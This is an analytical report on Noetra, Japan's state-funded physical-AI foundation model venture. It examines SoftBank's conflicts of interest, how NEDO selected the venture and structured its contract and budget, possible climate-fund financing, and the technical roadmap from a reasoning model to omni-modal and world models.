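台灣產經新聞網 reported that the chips would go to Sakai, a city in Osaka Prefecture where SoftBank Corp. is building a large data centre. If they went into a SoftBank building, SoftBank Corp. could charge for the space and power even though the state owned the chips. It has considered a similar arrangement before. According to its *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing* for that quarter, in February 2025 it expected to provide infrastructure, including land, if OpenAI needed a data centre in Japan.

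However, it would not be SoftBank Corp.'s preferred kind of business. The company explained in its *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026) that leasing buildings to customers who bring their own chips earns low margins, and that it would rather install its own chips and sell computing as a cloud service. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Noetra has also said it will build the data centre itself. A report that names only the city doesn't establish whose land or electricity Noetra will use.

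Several safeguards limit what SoftBank Corp. could gain. The state owns the chips, so the company cannot treat them as its own. NEDO's management and yearly reviews add some outside control. At the July workshop, Takuya Watanabe, a METI official, said the ministry would prioritize transparency and returning the results to the public.

These safeguards cover the project as a whole but don't show how Noetra will handle purchases from its own shareholders. Japanese company law requires approval from the board or the shareholders when a director does business with the company on someone else's behalf. That rule doesn't automatically cover a purchase from a company where the director also works. Noetra could easily publish its contracts with shareholders, or at least confirm that Tamba takes no part in decisions about buying from SoftBank Corp.

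### Is the OpenAI stake a conflict of interest or a hedge?

SoftBank Group led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's report on the new company. It had also agreed to pay $3 billion a year to use OpenAI's products throughout the group, according to SoftBank Group's *OpenAIおよびソフトバンクグループが提携し、企業用最先端AIを開発・販売することに合意* (2025). On June 24, 2026, six days before Noetra's selection, chief executive Masayoshi Son told SoftBank Group shareholders that the company would concentrate on AI models, chips, infrastructure and robotics. Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* mentions OpenAI and stakes in robotics companies among the group's investments in these areas.

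SoftBank Corp., the SoftBank Group subsidiary involved in Noetra, also works directly with OpenAI. The two SoftBank companies and OpenAI launched a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, on November 5, 2025 (SoftBank Group, 2025). The venture sells Japanese companies Crystal intelligence, a package of OpenAI's products adapted to large organisations.

This creates a conflict of interest. Noetra's first model is meant to be the core of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and OpenAI's products do similar work. SoftBank Corp. might earn more from a bank that chose OpenAI over Noetra. Tamba will also learn a good deal about what Noetra's other shareholders want from AI, which would be useful to SoftBank Corp.'s sales staff. The overlap with OpenAI should shrink as Noetra moves towards robots, but SoftBank Group's robotics investments may compete with FANUC or Yaskawa, which could create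 a new conflict.

The other reading is that SoftBank is hedging. In February 2025 SoftBank Corp. said it wanted to both develop its own language models and work with OpenAI. A year later it said the two had "different positioning", with sovereign data centres and cloud services meant to protect Japan's important information, and OpenAI pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) and systems beyond it. SoftBank profits through OpenAI if Japanese companies are content with American models, and it also has a share in Noetra in case they insist on a domestic one. The state is bearing much of Noetra's cost.

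The two readings are compatible. Hedging explains why SoftBank Corp. joined, and it also gives the company a reason to want Noetra to succeed, since the hedge would be worthless if Noetra failed. It is still unclear what SoftBank Corp. would do when both products compete for the same customer. But it has assigned its own Sarashina developers to Noetra, which would be odd if it wanted to keep the project weak. The planned release of the weights also helps, because SoftBank Corp. could not easily keep a good model off the market once other Japanese companies had copies.

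### Could 44 investors produce a model that is "optimal for no one"?

IDC sees a larger danger in the number of investors. It expects companies that hand over confidential field data to ask for something in return. One might want the model optimised for its own products, and another might want its industry to come first. If Noetra tried to meet all these demands, the model could become "optimal for no one". In September, the Japanese business magazine FACTA expressed a similar concern more harshly in *「44社出資」の利害調整／後悔の予感しかない国策AI「ノエトラ」* (2026), a headline that pairs reconciling 44 investors' interests with a premonition of regret.

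The investors in the table might want Noetra to prioritize different things. DMG Mori, which makes machine tools, might want more training time spent on vibration and the sound of cutting metal. Kajima might want video of construction sites, and a bank might want contracts and regulations. A robot maker may need a model small enough to run inside a machine, while an office user may prefer a larger one that reasons better. Training time is limited, so Noetra won't be able to give everyone what they want.

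Companies are meant to adapt the general model themselves, which removes many of the possible disputes over what goes into it. DMG Mori, for example, could add its vibration recordings when it does so, without persuading Kajima or the banks that the recordings belong in the shared model. The companies would still have to agree on the shared model's size, the mix of general training data and the order of releases. The current order suits office users best, because the model that understands physical space is not due until fiscal 2030.

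Noetra's investors also can't set the project's goals, because NEDO sets them, and the yearly review could reveal that a model had lost its focus. These checks protect Noetra better from its shareholders than from the government, which has its own aims for 18 areas of work.

Most investors have little formal power because their stakes are small, and people who have built models before make the technical decisions. IDC considers the technical side to be "on solid ground" because of their experience. That seems generous, because Sarashina and PLaMo show that the leaders can train language models from scratch, but a model of the physical world is a different task. Preferred Networks does have relevant experience with mobile robots and control systems for oil refineries.

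IDC still wants to see governance that protects the developers from the investors' demands. In the joint announcement, Noetra named no director apart from Tamba and did not explain who decides when investors disagree. IDC suggests watching what Noetra chooses to leave out of its first reasoning model, which the company plans to develop in phases from fiscal 2026.

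## How was Noetra chosen, and on what terms will it be paid?

NEDO selected Noetra and AIST through a public call with outside reviewers, but it designed the call so that only one large group was likely to win. It has not published the number of applicants. The state is paying for the work under a research contract, although news reports often describe the money as a subsidy. Noetra's shareholders don't have to match the payments.

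### Four weeks to apply

The call ran from March 24 to noon on April 22, 2026. Applicants had to file through the government's online system, which requires a digital business ID. NEDO warned in its guidelines that this ID can take more than two weeks to obtain, so a company without one had to request it soon after the call opened.

Four weeks is short for a plan to spend hundreds of billions of yen. A year earlier, applicants had about eight weeks for smaller programmes. NEDO's GENIAC call was open from March 14 to May 8 (*「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領*, 2025), and its call for a robot data platform was open from March 31 to May 29 (*「ポスト 5G 情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボティクス分野の生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発に向けたデータプラットフォームに係る開発（委託）」に係る公募要領*, 2025). However, another call by NEDO (2026) ran from May 18 to June 16, exactly as long as the one Noetra won, so the agency probably didn't choose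 the short deadline to suit Noetra.

Applicants had to be Japanese companies or universities with a research site in Japan, but they could bring in foreign partners that had special research abilities or could help set international standards. NEDO normally asked for three years of accounts, but a newly founded company could submit whatever it had. NEDO also accepted a "clear prospect" of having the necessary staff and organisation. Noetra needed this flexibility because it had only just been set up.

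The cap on each proposal made it unlikely that NEDO would choose two winners. Applicants could request up to 383.4 billion yen per proposal for fiscal 2026, 99 percent of the project's budget for that year. NEDO could have split the money between two cheaper proposals, but each would have had to cover both the development and exploratory tracks.

### Seven groups of criteria and six reviewers

NEDO sorted its selection criteria into seven groups:

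| Group | What the reviewers had to examine |
|---|---|
| Fit with the project | Whether the work serves the project's purpose, respects other people's rights in data and models, and keeps technology from leaking |
| Technical goals | Whether the applicant set measurable goals, justified them and explained how to reach them |
| Plan | The schedule, computing, data and main risks |
| Experience and organisation | Whether the developers had trained foundation models from scratch, combined several kinds of data and run large GPU systems, and who would make decisions |
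| Range of developers | Whether good people could join from other employers, from abroad and partway through |
| Route to use | How other companies would build specialised models on the result and bring them to users |
| Publication | What the applicant would publish, what it would protect and how quickly it could publish |

NEDO did not publish weights for these groups. It promised extra points to employers with government certificates for promoting women, supporting parents or hiring young people, and to bids in which a smaller company or startup had an important role as a direct contractor.

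The fifth group favoured a company like Noetra. NEDO wanted developers to take part regardless of their employer, and the applicant to keep changing its staffing during the project. A new company with engineers on loan from several firms can do this more easily than an established company with its own permanent team. The requirement was practical, because few people in Japan have trained large models and they work for different companies. But it must have made the call less attractive to a company that wanted to bid alone.

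Six outside reviewers met on June 3, and NEDO has published their names. Hitoshi Matsubara, dean of engineering at Kyoto Tachibana University, chaired the committee. The other academics were Masashi Sugiyama, who heads the AI centre of the national research institute RIKEN and teaches at the University of Tokyo, and Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University. The committee also included Akiko Murakami, who runs Japan's AI Safety Institute and is an executive at the insurer SOMPO Holdings. The last two members were Takuya Kudo, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, and Atsushi Suzuki, an engineer at Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary.

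None of the listed reviewers' employers is among Noetra's 42 named investors. NEDO also planned to show reviewers a summary of each proposal beforehand so they could declare conflicts of interest, and it let applicants name people they considered conflicted. Suzuki's presence is a little surprising because Microsoft sells AI services that a Japanese model might replace. If that interest mattered, it would more likely have counted against Noetra.

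NEDO's internal contract committee was to meet in mid-June. The agency also planned to interview the heads of the likely winners to check that their management was committed. It deliberated in private and explains a rejection only to the rejected applicant. Since NEDO listed only the winning proposal, outsiders can't tell whether anyone else bid against Noetra.

### Was the result settled before the call opened?

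The government probably expected Noetra to win. Jiji Press reported the planned 1 trillion yen and SoftBank Corp.'s involvement on December 21, 2025, three months before the call. A day later, Çelebi (2025), in *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI*, wrote that the government "will provide" the money to a planned company, without mentioning any competition. The article cited an unnamed source and named SoftBank Group instead of SoftBank Corp.

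The government had also decided the first-year budget before it could have read Noetra's proposal. NEDO published its cap on March 24, and METI included the full 387.3 billion yen in its budget tables of April 3, almost three weeks before the deadline. To set that figure, METI needed some idea of what the chips and computing would cost, and it probably discussed this with the companies planning Noetra.

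However, the leaked plan still had to pass NEDO's review. NEDO published its criteria and named the reviewers, whom it appointed from outside the project. They could have rejected the proposal, and NEDO could have selected it on condition that the budget or the team changed. NEDO has not said whether it set any such condition.

The government can also argue that hardly anyone else was qualified. A serious applicant needed people who had trained models from scratch, experience with very large computers and research partners abroad. Several Japanese developers with relevant experience joined Noetra, including SoftBank Corp., NEC and Preferred Networks. The clearest possible rival outside the group was NTT, which has developed its own language model, tsuzumi. Unless NTT had started earlier, it would have had only four weeks to build a consortium with a strong research partner. There is no public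 sign that it applied.

But the government was partly responsible for the shortage of rivals. Once the press had reported the plan, other developers had more reason to join than to prepare a competing bid. The lack of competition is therefore weak evidence of how many groups could have formed if the government had announced the project openly in December and given everyone six months.

The government most likely wanted Japan's developers to work together, then used the call for proposals to test the group that resulted. This was reasonable when skilled people are so scarce, but it weakened the competition. It also makes the price hard to judge, because no rival bid is available for comparison. NEDO could clear up some of this by publishing the number of bids and a summary of the reviewers' comments.

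### A research contract, not a subsidy

METI gives the 387.3 billion yen to NEDO as a grant, and NEDO commissions Noetra and AIST to carry out the project. Formally, NEDO is buying research, though Jiji Press described the money as "aid" and News On Japan called the companies recipients of "support".

A Japanese industrial subsidy usually covers only part of a company's costs. METI's budget tables list subsidies of at most half the cost of a new factory for chip manufacturers, and of one third to two thirds for other chip and telecommunications projects. If Noetra received a subsidy of one half for a project costing 383.4 billion yen, its shareholders would have to provide the other 191.7 billion yen in the first year alone. Under a commissioned contract, the shareholders would not have to provide this money because the state pays for the agreed work.

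In return, the state keeps most of what it pays for. Under the guidelines, NEDO will own any equipment that costs at least 500,000 yen and has a legal service life of a year or more. AIST is an exception, since national research institutes normally keep the equipment they buy. NEDO will also hold the intellectual property from the development track.

NEDO has not yet decided who will get its equipment after the project, and plans to settle this with the contractors while the work is under way. The equipment could still be valuable when the project ends in March 2031. Noetra expects its main computer to open in June 2028, so the chips would have been in use for less than three years. Whoever receives them could continue training models or rent them out.

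NEDO justified fully funding the contract by the public purpose of the model and the size of the initial investment. But full funding gives the investors less to lose, and a company that pays nothing may prefer to continue a failing project that it would have a strong reason to stop if it had to pay half the cost. METI intends to track how much related investment the contractors make during the project, but in April it had not yet set a target.

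If a contractor misuses NEDO's money, NEDO can recover some or all of it and bar the contractor from new NEDO contracts for up to three years. These penalties are for misconduct, so NEDO would deal with a disappointing model in the project's regular reviews.

### Why 387.3 billion yen when the cap was 383.4 billion?

METI's whole budget for the project in fiscal 2026 is 387.3 billion yen, but a single proposal could normally request at most 383.4 billion yen. Reports that Noetra will receive 387.3 billion yen therefore slightly overstate the amount, even before AIST receives its share.

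NEDO hasn't explained the remaining 3.9 billion yen. Part of it is probably for studies of technology, policy and markets, which NEDO planned to commission separately, and some may be for administering the project. A diagram in METI's April evaluation plan shows a third figure, 378.299 billion yen, but this is almost certainly a typo for 387.299 billion, which rounds to the official amount.

If the five-year total reaches 1 trillion yen, the rest of the sum is simple:

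- 1,000 billion yen minus 387.3 billion leaves 612.7 billion for fiscal 2027 to 2030.
- Divided equally, that is about 153 billion yen a year.
- The first year accounts for about 39 percent of the total.

The yearly payments are unlikely to be equal. NEDO asked each applicant to estimate how much it needed in each of the five years and in total, but Noetra's figures are not public. Fiscal 2027 could be expensive because Noetra plans to start building its computer in April 2027.

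That date also makes the large first-year budget harder to understand, since fiscal 2026 ends on March 31, 2027. Salaries can't explain it, because even at 30 million yen a year each, the roughly 100 engineers on the development track would cost only 3 billion yen, less than 1 percent of the cap. Most of the money must be for computing, probably including early payments for chips. NEDO may also be able to carry some of it into the next year, as similar agencies often can with state grants.

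The first contract runs to the end of March 2028, covering two budget years. If payments after the first year are equal, it would be worth about 540 billion yen. The state would therefore commit more than half of the expected total before it has to decide on a second contract, unless a review reduces the budget for fiscal 2027.

### What can the reviews change?

The state can limit its losses mainly through the yearly stage gate, when NEDO's reviewers can end the project, change its goals or expand it. The reviewers also consider progress elsewhere, so a model could meet its original goal and still fail to justify more money if foreign developers had moved further ahead.

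METI's plan is more detailed than NEDO's. METI wants experts to hold short check-ins every quarter to look at progress and risks and suggest corrections. It also plans two stage-gate reviews a year, compared with one in NEDO's plan. One approves the request for the next year's budget, and the other approves the payment. The ministry promises to publish the results, apart from confidential details.

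The first of these approvals, for fiscal 2027, can't have been very demanding. METI was preparing its budget request in August 2026, before NEDO was due to sign the contract, so there was almost no work to judge.

The most important decision comes in early 2028, when the first contract is about to expire. The timing is awkward:

- March 2028: the first contract ends.
- June 2028: Noetra's own computer is due to open.
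- Fiscal 2028: NEDO carries out its mid-term evaluation of the whole project.
- March 2029: the first major technical goal, a model that handles text, images, video and sound, falls due.

NEDO will have to decide on a new contract before Noetra has used the computer that accounts for much of the cost. The agency will be able to judge the early language models and any multimodal work Noetra has done on rented machines. A short extension to early 2029 would let NEDO see the first multimodal model before committing to the last two years.

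There is also no published score below which the project must stop. In April, METI left the performance goals for fiscal 2026 to the committee that would select the contractor, and those for fiscal 2028 to the governing board and the stage-gate reviewers. Some flexibility makes sense, because fixed goals would soon be out of date in such a fast-moving field. But reviewers may find it easier to lower a goal than to cancel a project that the prime minister called "the banner of Japan's resurgence" at the July launch, according to GENIAC.

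Another weakness is that NEDO asked applicants whether they would be willing to lend it employees. Such loans give a public body technical knowledge it might otherwise lack, but if Noetra's shareholders lend people to NEDO, the agency should keep those employees away from decisions about Noetra.

### Is climate money paying for it?

Money from the Japanese government's green transformation (GX) programme probably pays for at least part of Noetra's project, but METI's published budget papers don't confirm it. GX aims to cut emissions while keeping industry competitive. The government finances much of the programme with special bonds, which it plans to repay from future charges on carbon emissions.

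GX funds have paid for similar work. Of the 332.8 billion yen that METI budgeted for AI and semiconductors at the start of fiscal 2025, 179.7 billion came from GX funds, according to the ministry's budget request for fiscal 2026. In that request, METI asked for AI and semiconductor money without naming an amount. The 387.3 billion yen for the model appeared later and, by the Cabinet Office's count, made up 77 percent of the government's total AI budget for fiscal 2026.

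Some entries in METI's April budget tables carry the note "partly GX", and the entry for Noetra's project does not. This doesn't rule out GX money, because the ministry seems to use the note only for projects with mixed funding. In the fiscal 2025 tables, the only AI or semiconductor project with the note had 150.2 billion yen from GX funds, 29.5 billion less than the GX total of 179.7 billion. Another project, on energy-saving AI chips, had a budget of exactly 29.5 billion yen and no note, so GX funds apparently paid for all of it.

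The conditions in the call are stronger evidence. NEDO made applicants submit a declaration on GX and show that their work would help reduce emissions in Japan. Large emitters must set a 2030 target for their own emissions, publish their progress each year and have an outside body verify their figures. If they miss the target, they must buy carbon credits or explain why. From fiscal 2026, they must also join a government-backed scheme for reporting emissions, unless they already do the equivalent.

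Noetra can probably avoid the strictest of these rules. Companies that emitted less than 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in fiscal 2022 may propose other measures instead, and Noetra did not exist then. Some of its shareholders, such as Nippon Steel and the power company JERA, are very large emitters, but they are not NEDO's contractors in this project.

Other conditions have no such exemption. Contractors must measure how much carbon dioxide the project saves, including in supply chains, and set a target for those savings. Their boards must approve a plan for competing internationally. Contractors must also take steps to secure staff, such as raising wages.

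METI has set a much larger target for the country. By 2035, it wants AI to help cut annual emissions from industry, transport and buildings by about 60 million tonnes. The calculation multiplies each sector's emissions in fiscal 2023 by a percentage that METI derived from reports by the International Energy Agency:

| Sector | Emissions, million tonnes | Expected cut | Saving, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
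| Industry | 340 | 9.6% | 33 |
| Transport | 190 | 4.0% | 8 |
| Buildings | 310 | 6.8% | 21 |
| Total | 840 | | about 61 |

These percentages cover the use of AI in general, so a factory that saved energy with an American model would count towards the target as much as one that used Noetra's. The calculation also leaves out the electricity Noetra will use for training. It is a reasonable estimate of how AI might affect Japan's emissions, but reviewers can't use it to decide whether Noetra's model has been worth the money.

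The contractors' own measurements should be more useful, if NEDO publishes them. In the milling factory, for example, engineers could compare the electricity used and metal scrapped per finished part before and after installing the model. They would also need to compare Noetra's model with an existing open-weight model, because otherwise they might credit Noetra with savings that any good model could have produced.

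### Has NEDO signed the contract?

NEDO planned to sign the contract in late August 2026, but there is no public confirmation that it did. Noetra had already announced the start of full-scale research and development in July, about six weeks before the planned signing. It may have paid for the early work with its investors' money, or begun with tasks that cost little.

The contract amount is not public either. NEDO told applicants that it might disclose contract amounts when outsiders ask, so a journalist or a member of the Diet, Japan's parliament, could ask for it. The figure would show whether NEDO reduced the budget before signing, and by how much. A breakdown would also show how much goes to AIST.

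METI planned to request 7.73 trillion yen in total for fiscal 2027, about 2.5 times its previous budget, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* on August 20. Much of the increase comes from expenses that the ministry moved into its main request from supplementary budgets, which the government passes during the year. It moved them because Prime Minister Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets.

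The request includes 1.43 trillion yen for physical AI, semiconductor production and other purposes, under a new category of investment spending with no preset ceiling. Jiji Press gave no separate figure for Noetra. An average payment of 153 billion yen would be about 11 percent of that total, so the request leaves room for the project to continue as planned, and even for a much larger payment in the year construction begins.

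A budget request is also only the first step. The finance ministry negotiates over it during the autumn, the cabinet normally approves a draft budget in late December, and the Diet votes on the draft in the new year. METI's tables for the fiscal 2026 budget listed the project separately. If METI does so again, its next tables will show the first actual budget figure for the remaining 612.7 billion yen.

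## What is Noetra supposed to build, and by when?

Noetra plans to build a language model that can reason, then a model that also handles images, video and sound, and finally AI that can predict how objects behave in physical space. It hopes to reach the last stage by March 2031. There is no public sign that it has released a model. The government has not published any score the models must achieve, and none of its technical targets requires a model to move a robot.

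| Due | Noetra's plan | Official target |
|---|---|---|
| In phases from fiscal 2026 | A reasoning model for Japanese text and AI agents | METI: the same basic performance as open models that Japanese companies commonly use |
| Fiscal 2028, ending March 2029 | An "omni-modal" model for text, images, video and audio | NEDO: recognition and reasoning across these kinds of data, and the ability to produce training data for other models |
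| Fiscal 2030, ending March 2031 | "Real-world Native AI" that understands space and physical properties | NEDO: reasoning that also covers physical space, as a base for companies' own physical AI models |

METI gave no date for matching the open models, but it calls this the first step, which fits the reasoning model best.

Noetra describes the later stages more cautiously. In its July announcement, it "aims to build" the reasoning model and "plans to develop" the omni-modal one, but will only "pursue the realization" of real-world native AI. NEDO, in its summary of the winning proposal, describes the final aim as contributing to such AI rather than delivering it.

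The stages will overlap. According to GENIAC, Yoshihisa Ijiri of Noetra told the July workshop that research on image generation would begin alongside the work on language, speech and vision. The ultimate goal of that research is a world model.

To see what each stage would add, suppose a worker at the milling factory wants a robot arm to pick brackets of a new design out of a crate of mixed metal brackets and lay them flat on a tray. Robots already pick parts from bins, but engineers often prepare the system for each part, for example by loading its 3D drawing. Picking out an unfamiliar bracket that is oily and half buried under others is much harder.

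### A reasoning model, from fiscal 2026

Noetra has not published its training method. Developers of reasoning models generally follow three steps:

1. In pretraining, the model reads a huge amount of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and predicts each next token. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 25 percent costs 1.39, and one of 50 percent costs 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty.
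2. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it does what a user asks instead of merely continuing the text.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

Noetra wants this model to understand Japanese well, reason logically and follow instructions. This requires a lot of good Japanese text, which is scarcer than English text. Preferred Networks, whose language model team is joining Noetra, used language models to write training data in fiscal 2025 to address this shortage. NEDO reports that the company also used the weights of a small model as the starting point for a larger one, which saved computing. It then cut a model from 31 billion parameters to 8 billion and retrained it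 with a larger model as the teacher. The aim was to match models up to ten times the size. Noetra could use the same methods, which would matter even more for models that have to run inside a machine.

In its February slides and April evaluation plan, METI proposed a modest first goal, a model about as good as the open models that Japanese companies generally use. It would then add more kinds of data and deeper reasoning step by step. METI did not name the open models or say whether Noetra has to match the versions of early 2026 or those available when its own model comes out. The difference could be large, because developers such as Alibaba release new versions several times a year.

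This is a sensible goal for a new team, but a company that cares only about quality would have no reason to switch to a model that only matches one it can already download. The early benefits would be a more secure supply and engineers who know how to train the next model.

In the factory, the reasoning model could read the worker's request and the written specification of the new bracket and divide the job into steps. As the core of an AI agent, it could also call other programs, such as the factory's existing camera software and robot controller. But it would not process the camera picture itself, so if the camera software failed to recognise the new bracket, the model would have little information to use.

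### Images, video and sound by fiscal 2028

A language model calculates with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and each token has its own vector. To add images, developers turn them into vectors of the same form. The usual method works like this:

1. Software cuts the picture into small squares. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 32 rows of 32 squares, or 1,024 in total.
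2. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, turns each square into a vector that reflects what the square shows and how it relates to the rest of the picture.
3. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses.
4. The image vectors join the word vectors in one sequence, and the language model calculates how they relate. It can then connect the words "new bracket" with the squares that show the bracket's edge.

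For sound, software makes a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and an encoder then turns short slices of the chart into vectors. Video is a series of pictures, often with sound, so it produces many more vectors. Ten seconds of video at only two pictures a second would produce more than 20,000 image vectors in the example above. Developers therefore compress video heavily, and the model can miss small or fast movements.

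The training data include pictures with captions, videos with transcripts, recorded speech, and documents that combine text and diagrams. An earlier Japanese project, run in fiscal 2023 and 2024 by Preferred Elements, a subsidiary of Preferred Networks, set out to build a multimodal model with 100 billion parameters. Preferred Elements planned to train the model on text first, then on instructions, images and finally speech, according to NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*. Noetra could add images and sound to its reasoning model in the same way, or it could train a new model on all the data together. Adding them later costs less and lets Noetra reuse its first model. Training on everything together can connect the kinds of data more closely, but requires another very large training run. Noetra hasn't announced which method it will use.

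NEDO also requires the model to be able to produce synthetic data by March 2029 for training companies' own models and more efficient models, a goal that does not appear in Noetra's public roadmap. For example, it could generate thousands of labelled pictures of brackets in different positions and lighting. A robot maker could use these to train a smaller model if Noetra's were too large to run on its robots. But if some of the labels were wrong, a model trained on them would repeat the errors.

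NEDO chose a 2029 target so that companies could start using the 2029 model while Noetra works on the final one. Noetra's own computer is due to open only nine months before that deadline, so a delay in construction would leave little time for a large training run.

With the omni-modal model, the factory could supply a picture of the crate and a drawing of the new bracket. The model could find three matching parts, detect that one is under another, and suggest where to grip each. It might also identify the hiss of a leaking suction cup in a microphone recording. It would be less reliable at predicting what happens when the arm pulls, because captioned pictures contain little information about weight or friction.

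### Predicting physical scenes by fiscal 2030

"Real-world native" is NEDO's term for AI that combines many kinds of data consistently enough to handle the digital and physical worlds together. The Cabinet Office describes a similar change in robotics, from robots that memorise actions to robots that "understand the world". In practice, Noetra would need a world model to build this kind of AI.

At its simplest, a world model is a function:

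next state = f(current state, action)

The state is a compact description of the scene, usually a set of vectors made from camera pictures. The action might be "move the gripper up by two centimetres". During training, the model receives a recorded scene and the action that followed, then predicts the next state. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference between this prediction and the recorded result. Video without recorded actions is also useful because it shows how objects fall, roll and hide one another, but it doesn't show what a robot must do to cause those changes.

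The model can predict several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into itself. A planning program uses these predictions to compare different series of actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. But small errors add up. If each step had an independent 99 percent chance of being right, a series of 50 steps would be entirely right only about 61 percent of the time. Robots therefore plan only a short way ahead in time, act, look again and make a new plan.

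Some world models predict the future scene as video, while others predict only its abstract state. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who sent a video message to the project's launch, has long argued for the abstract approach because most details in a video don't matter for planning. Noetra seems to lean towards producing images. Daisuke Okanohara, who leads its model development, spoke at the workshop of a "generative foundation model" alongside the reasoning model, and GENIAC described the final goal as a model that can understand and generate the physical world. Generated video is useful as synthetic training data, but it can look convincing and still be physically wrong. For example, it might show a bracket sliding smoothly when the real one would catch on its neighbour.

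World models are not new technology. Nvidia's Cosmos models are one example, and Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, listed version 3.5 in October. The harder problem for Noetra is getting data that other developers lack. METI official Toshikazu Okuya told the workshop that the project would work with GENIAC on its own datasets about friction and touch. In *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026), a set of slides from July, METI listed several GENIAC datasets in preparation that could help:

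- about 5,000 hours of touch, vision and movement data on fine manual work in factories, from Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Yaskawa and FANUC
- about 8,000 hours of factory work filmed from the workers' point of view, with the positions of their hands, and about 2,000 hours of robot movements
- about 7,000 hours of robot movements in 35 homes
- about 10,000 hours of housework by experienced cleaners and helpers, recorded from their point of view

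These add up to about 32,000 hours, or less than four years of continuous recording. In a March 2026 presentation, *ロボット基盤モデルへの取組み*, Yukiyasu Domae, who directs AIST's robotics research for the project, described a "100,000-year data gap" between robot data and the text and images on the internet. An hour of robot movement and an hour of reading aren't really comparable, so the number is only a rough guide, but it does show that Japan can't close the gap with recordings alone. Noetra will probably also need a lot of ordinary video and simulated data, and can use the factory recordings to correct what the model learns from that data. It still needs permission to use the recordings.

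With a good world model, the robot could compare several ways to grip one of the brackets before moving its arm. The model might predict that pulling the bracket straight up would drag its neighbour along, but that sliding it left first would free it. The prediction could still be wrong if the bracket were heavier or oilier than it looked.

### From an instruction to a moving arm

The arm also needs a model that chooses its movements. One common type is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in pictures and instructions and produces robot commands. Robots traditionally used separate software to recognise objects, plan and control the motors. A VLA combines much of this work:

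1. The worker's instruction, the latest camera pictures and the positions of the arm's joints enter the model as vectors.
2. The model relates the words to the objects in the pictures, as an omni-modal model does.
3. It produces a short series of movements. For an arm with six joints and a gripper, each step might consist of seven numbers, so 50 steps would take 350. Some models produce these numbers as tokens, one after another. Others start with random numbers and refine them together until they form a smooth movement.
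4. A conventional controller turns the numbers into motor currents and enforces limits on speed and force. After part or all of the series, the model receives new pictures and produces the next movements. If the bracket slips, the arm can adjust.

Developers usually train a VLA on demonstrations. A person guides the robot by remote control while a computer records the pictures and movements, and training brings the model's movements closer to the recorded ones. A world model can help by testing proposed movements in advance or producing extra practice scenes.

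Adapting an existing robot model can take only a few hours of data. Domae reported that AIST adapted one called MT-ACT with 1,100 demonstrations, averaging 20 seconds each and totaling about six hours, and built a system that followed spoken or written instructions. The result makes the milling factory's task look realistic, but AIST adapted the model for its own setup, so six hours of data may not be enough for every crate in every factory.

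Noetra may not build a model that directly controls machines. Okanohara told the workshop that the project's objective was AI that can understand the real world and "take concrete action". NEDO's final target is narrower and requires a model that reasons about physical space and serves as a base for companies' models. NEDO separately funds models that directly control machines. One such programme, worth about 20 billion yen, covers self-driving vehicles, drones and ships. At its February briefing, officials required every developer to test its model where customers would use it. NEDO's plan for Noetra includes tests of how well the model suits real tasks, but does not require a trial at a real workplace.

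Touch is also missing from Noetra's roadmap, which mentions text, images, video and audio. The pressure on a robot's fingers matters a great deal when a part is oily. NEDO has a separate project of up to 10 billion yen to combine vision, touch, force and language so that a robot can keep adjusting its movements during contact. The robot would do the processing on board to avoid delays (NEDO). A company would probably have to combine Noetra's model with a robot model, suitable sensors and its own safety system to get the bracket onto the tray.

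### How is AIST's research meant to reach Noetra?

AIST's exploratory track has five research areas, and most of them match a problem that Noetra will face at a particular stage.

Okanohara's area, "principle discovery and efficiency", is the most general. It covers how AI models work internally, how they can learn from limited data, and how they can keep learning after their first training. Continued learning is important in factories because materials and tools change. Today's models tend to lose some of what they learned earlier when developers train them on new data. If Okanohara's team finds a good solution, the milling factory could train the model on a new bracket without making it worse at handling the old ones.

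The agents area, led by Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, is relevant to the reasoning model from the start. It covers cooperation among large numbers of agents, understanding a situation from a person's point of view, and recognising needs that people haven't put into words. Neubig plans to share simulation environments and methods for evaluation and reinforcement learning, which Noetra could use directly in training.

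Two research areas should help most with the omni-modal model. Shinji Watanabe, also of Carnegie Mellon, leads research on speech, background noise, music and signals from the body. Ijiri leads research on vision and 3D, including general vision models, how people handle objects, and generating physically consistent video. His work should also contribute to the world model.

Domae's area is the closest to the bin-picking task. It covers robotics and digital twins (virtual copies of real equipment or places). His team wants to develop a VLA that works with people, transfer skills between robots with different bodies, and help robots adapt when their surroundings change. If a skill could move from one arm to another, companies would not need to collect a full set of demonstrations for every robot.

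AIST can draw on a three-year project it began in 2024 to develop foundation models for images, sound and 3D point clouds, which are sets of measured points on the surfaces of objects. Yutaka Satoh, a senior AIST researcher, writes in his overview of the project that the institute planned it in 2023, before physical AI had attracted wide attention.

Okanohara said Noetra would build the research findings into its model as it develops, and the shared leadership should help. But there is no published procedure for deciding which findings Noetra adopts, or when. Timing will limit the choice, because changing a model's basic design midway through a large training run usually means starting again. A discovery in late 2028 would probably come too late for the omni-modal model, though Noetra could still use it in the final one. Better training data or a new test would be easier to adopt late.

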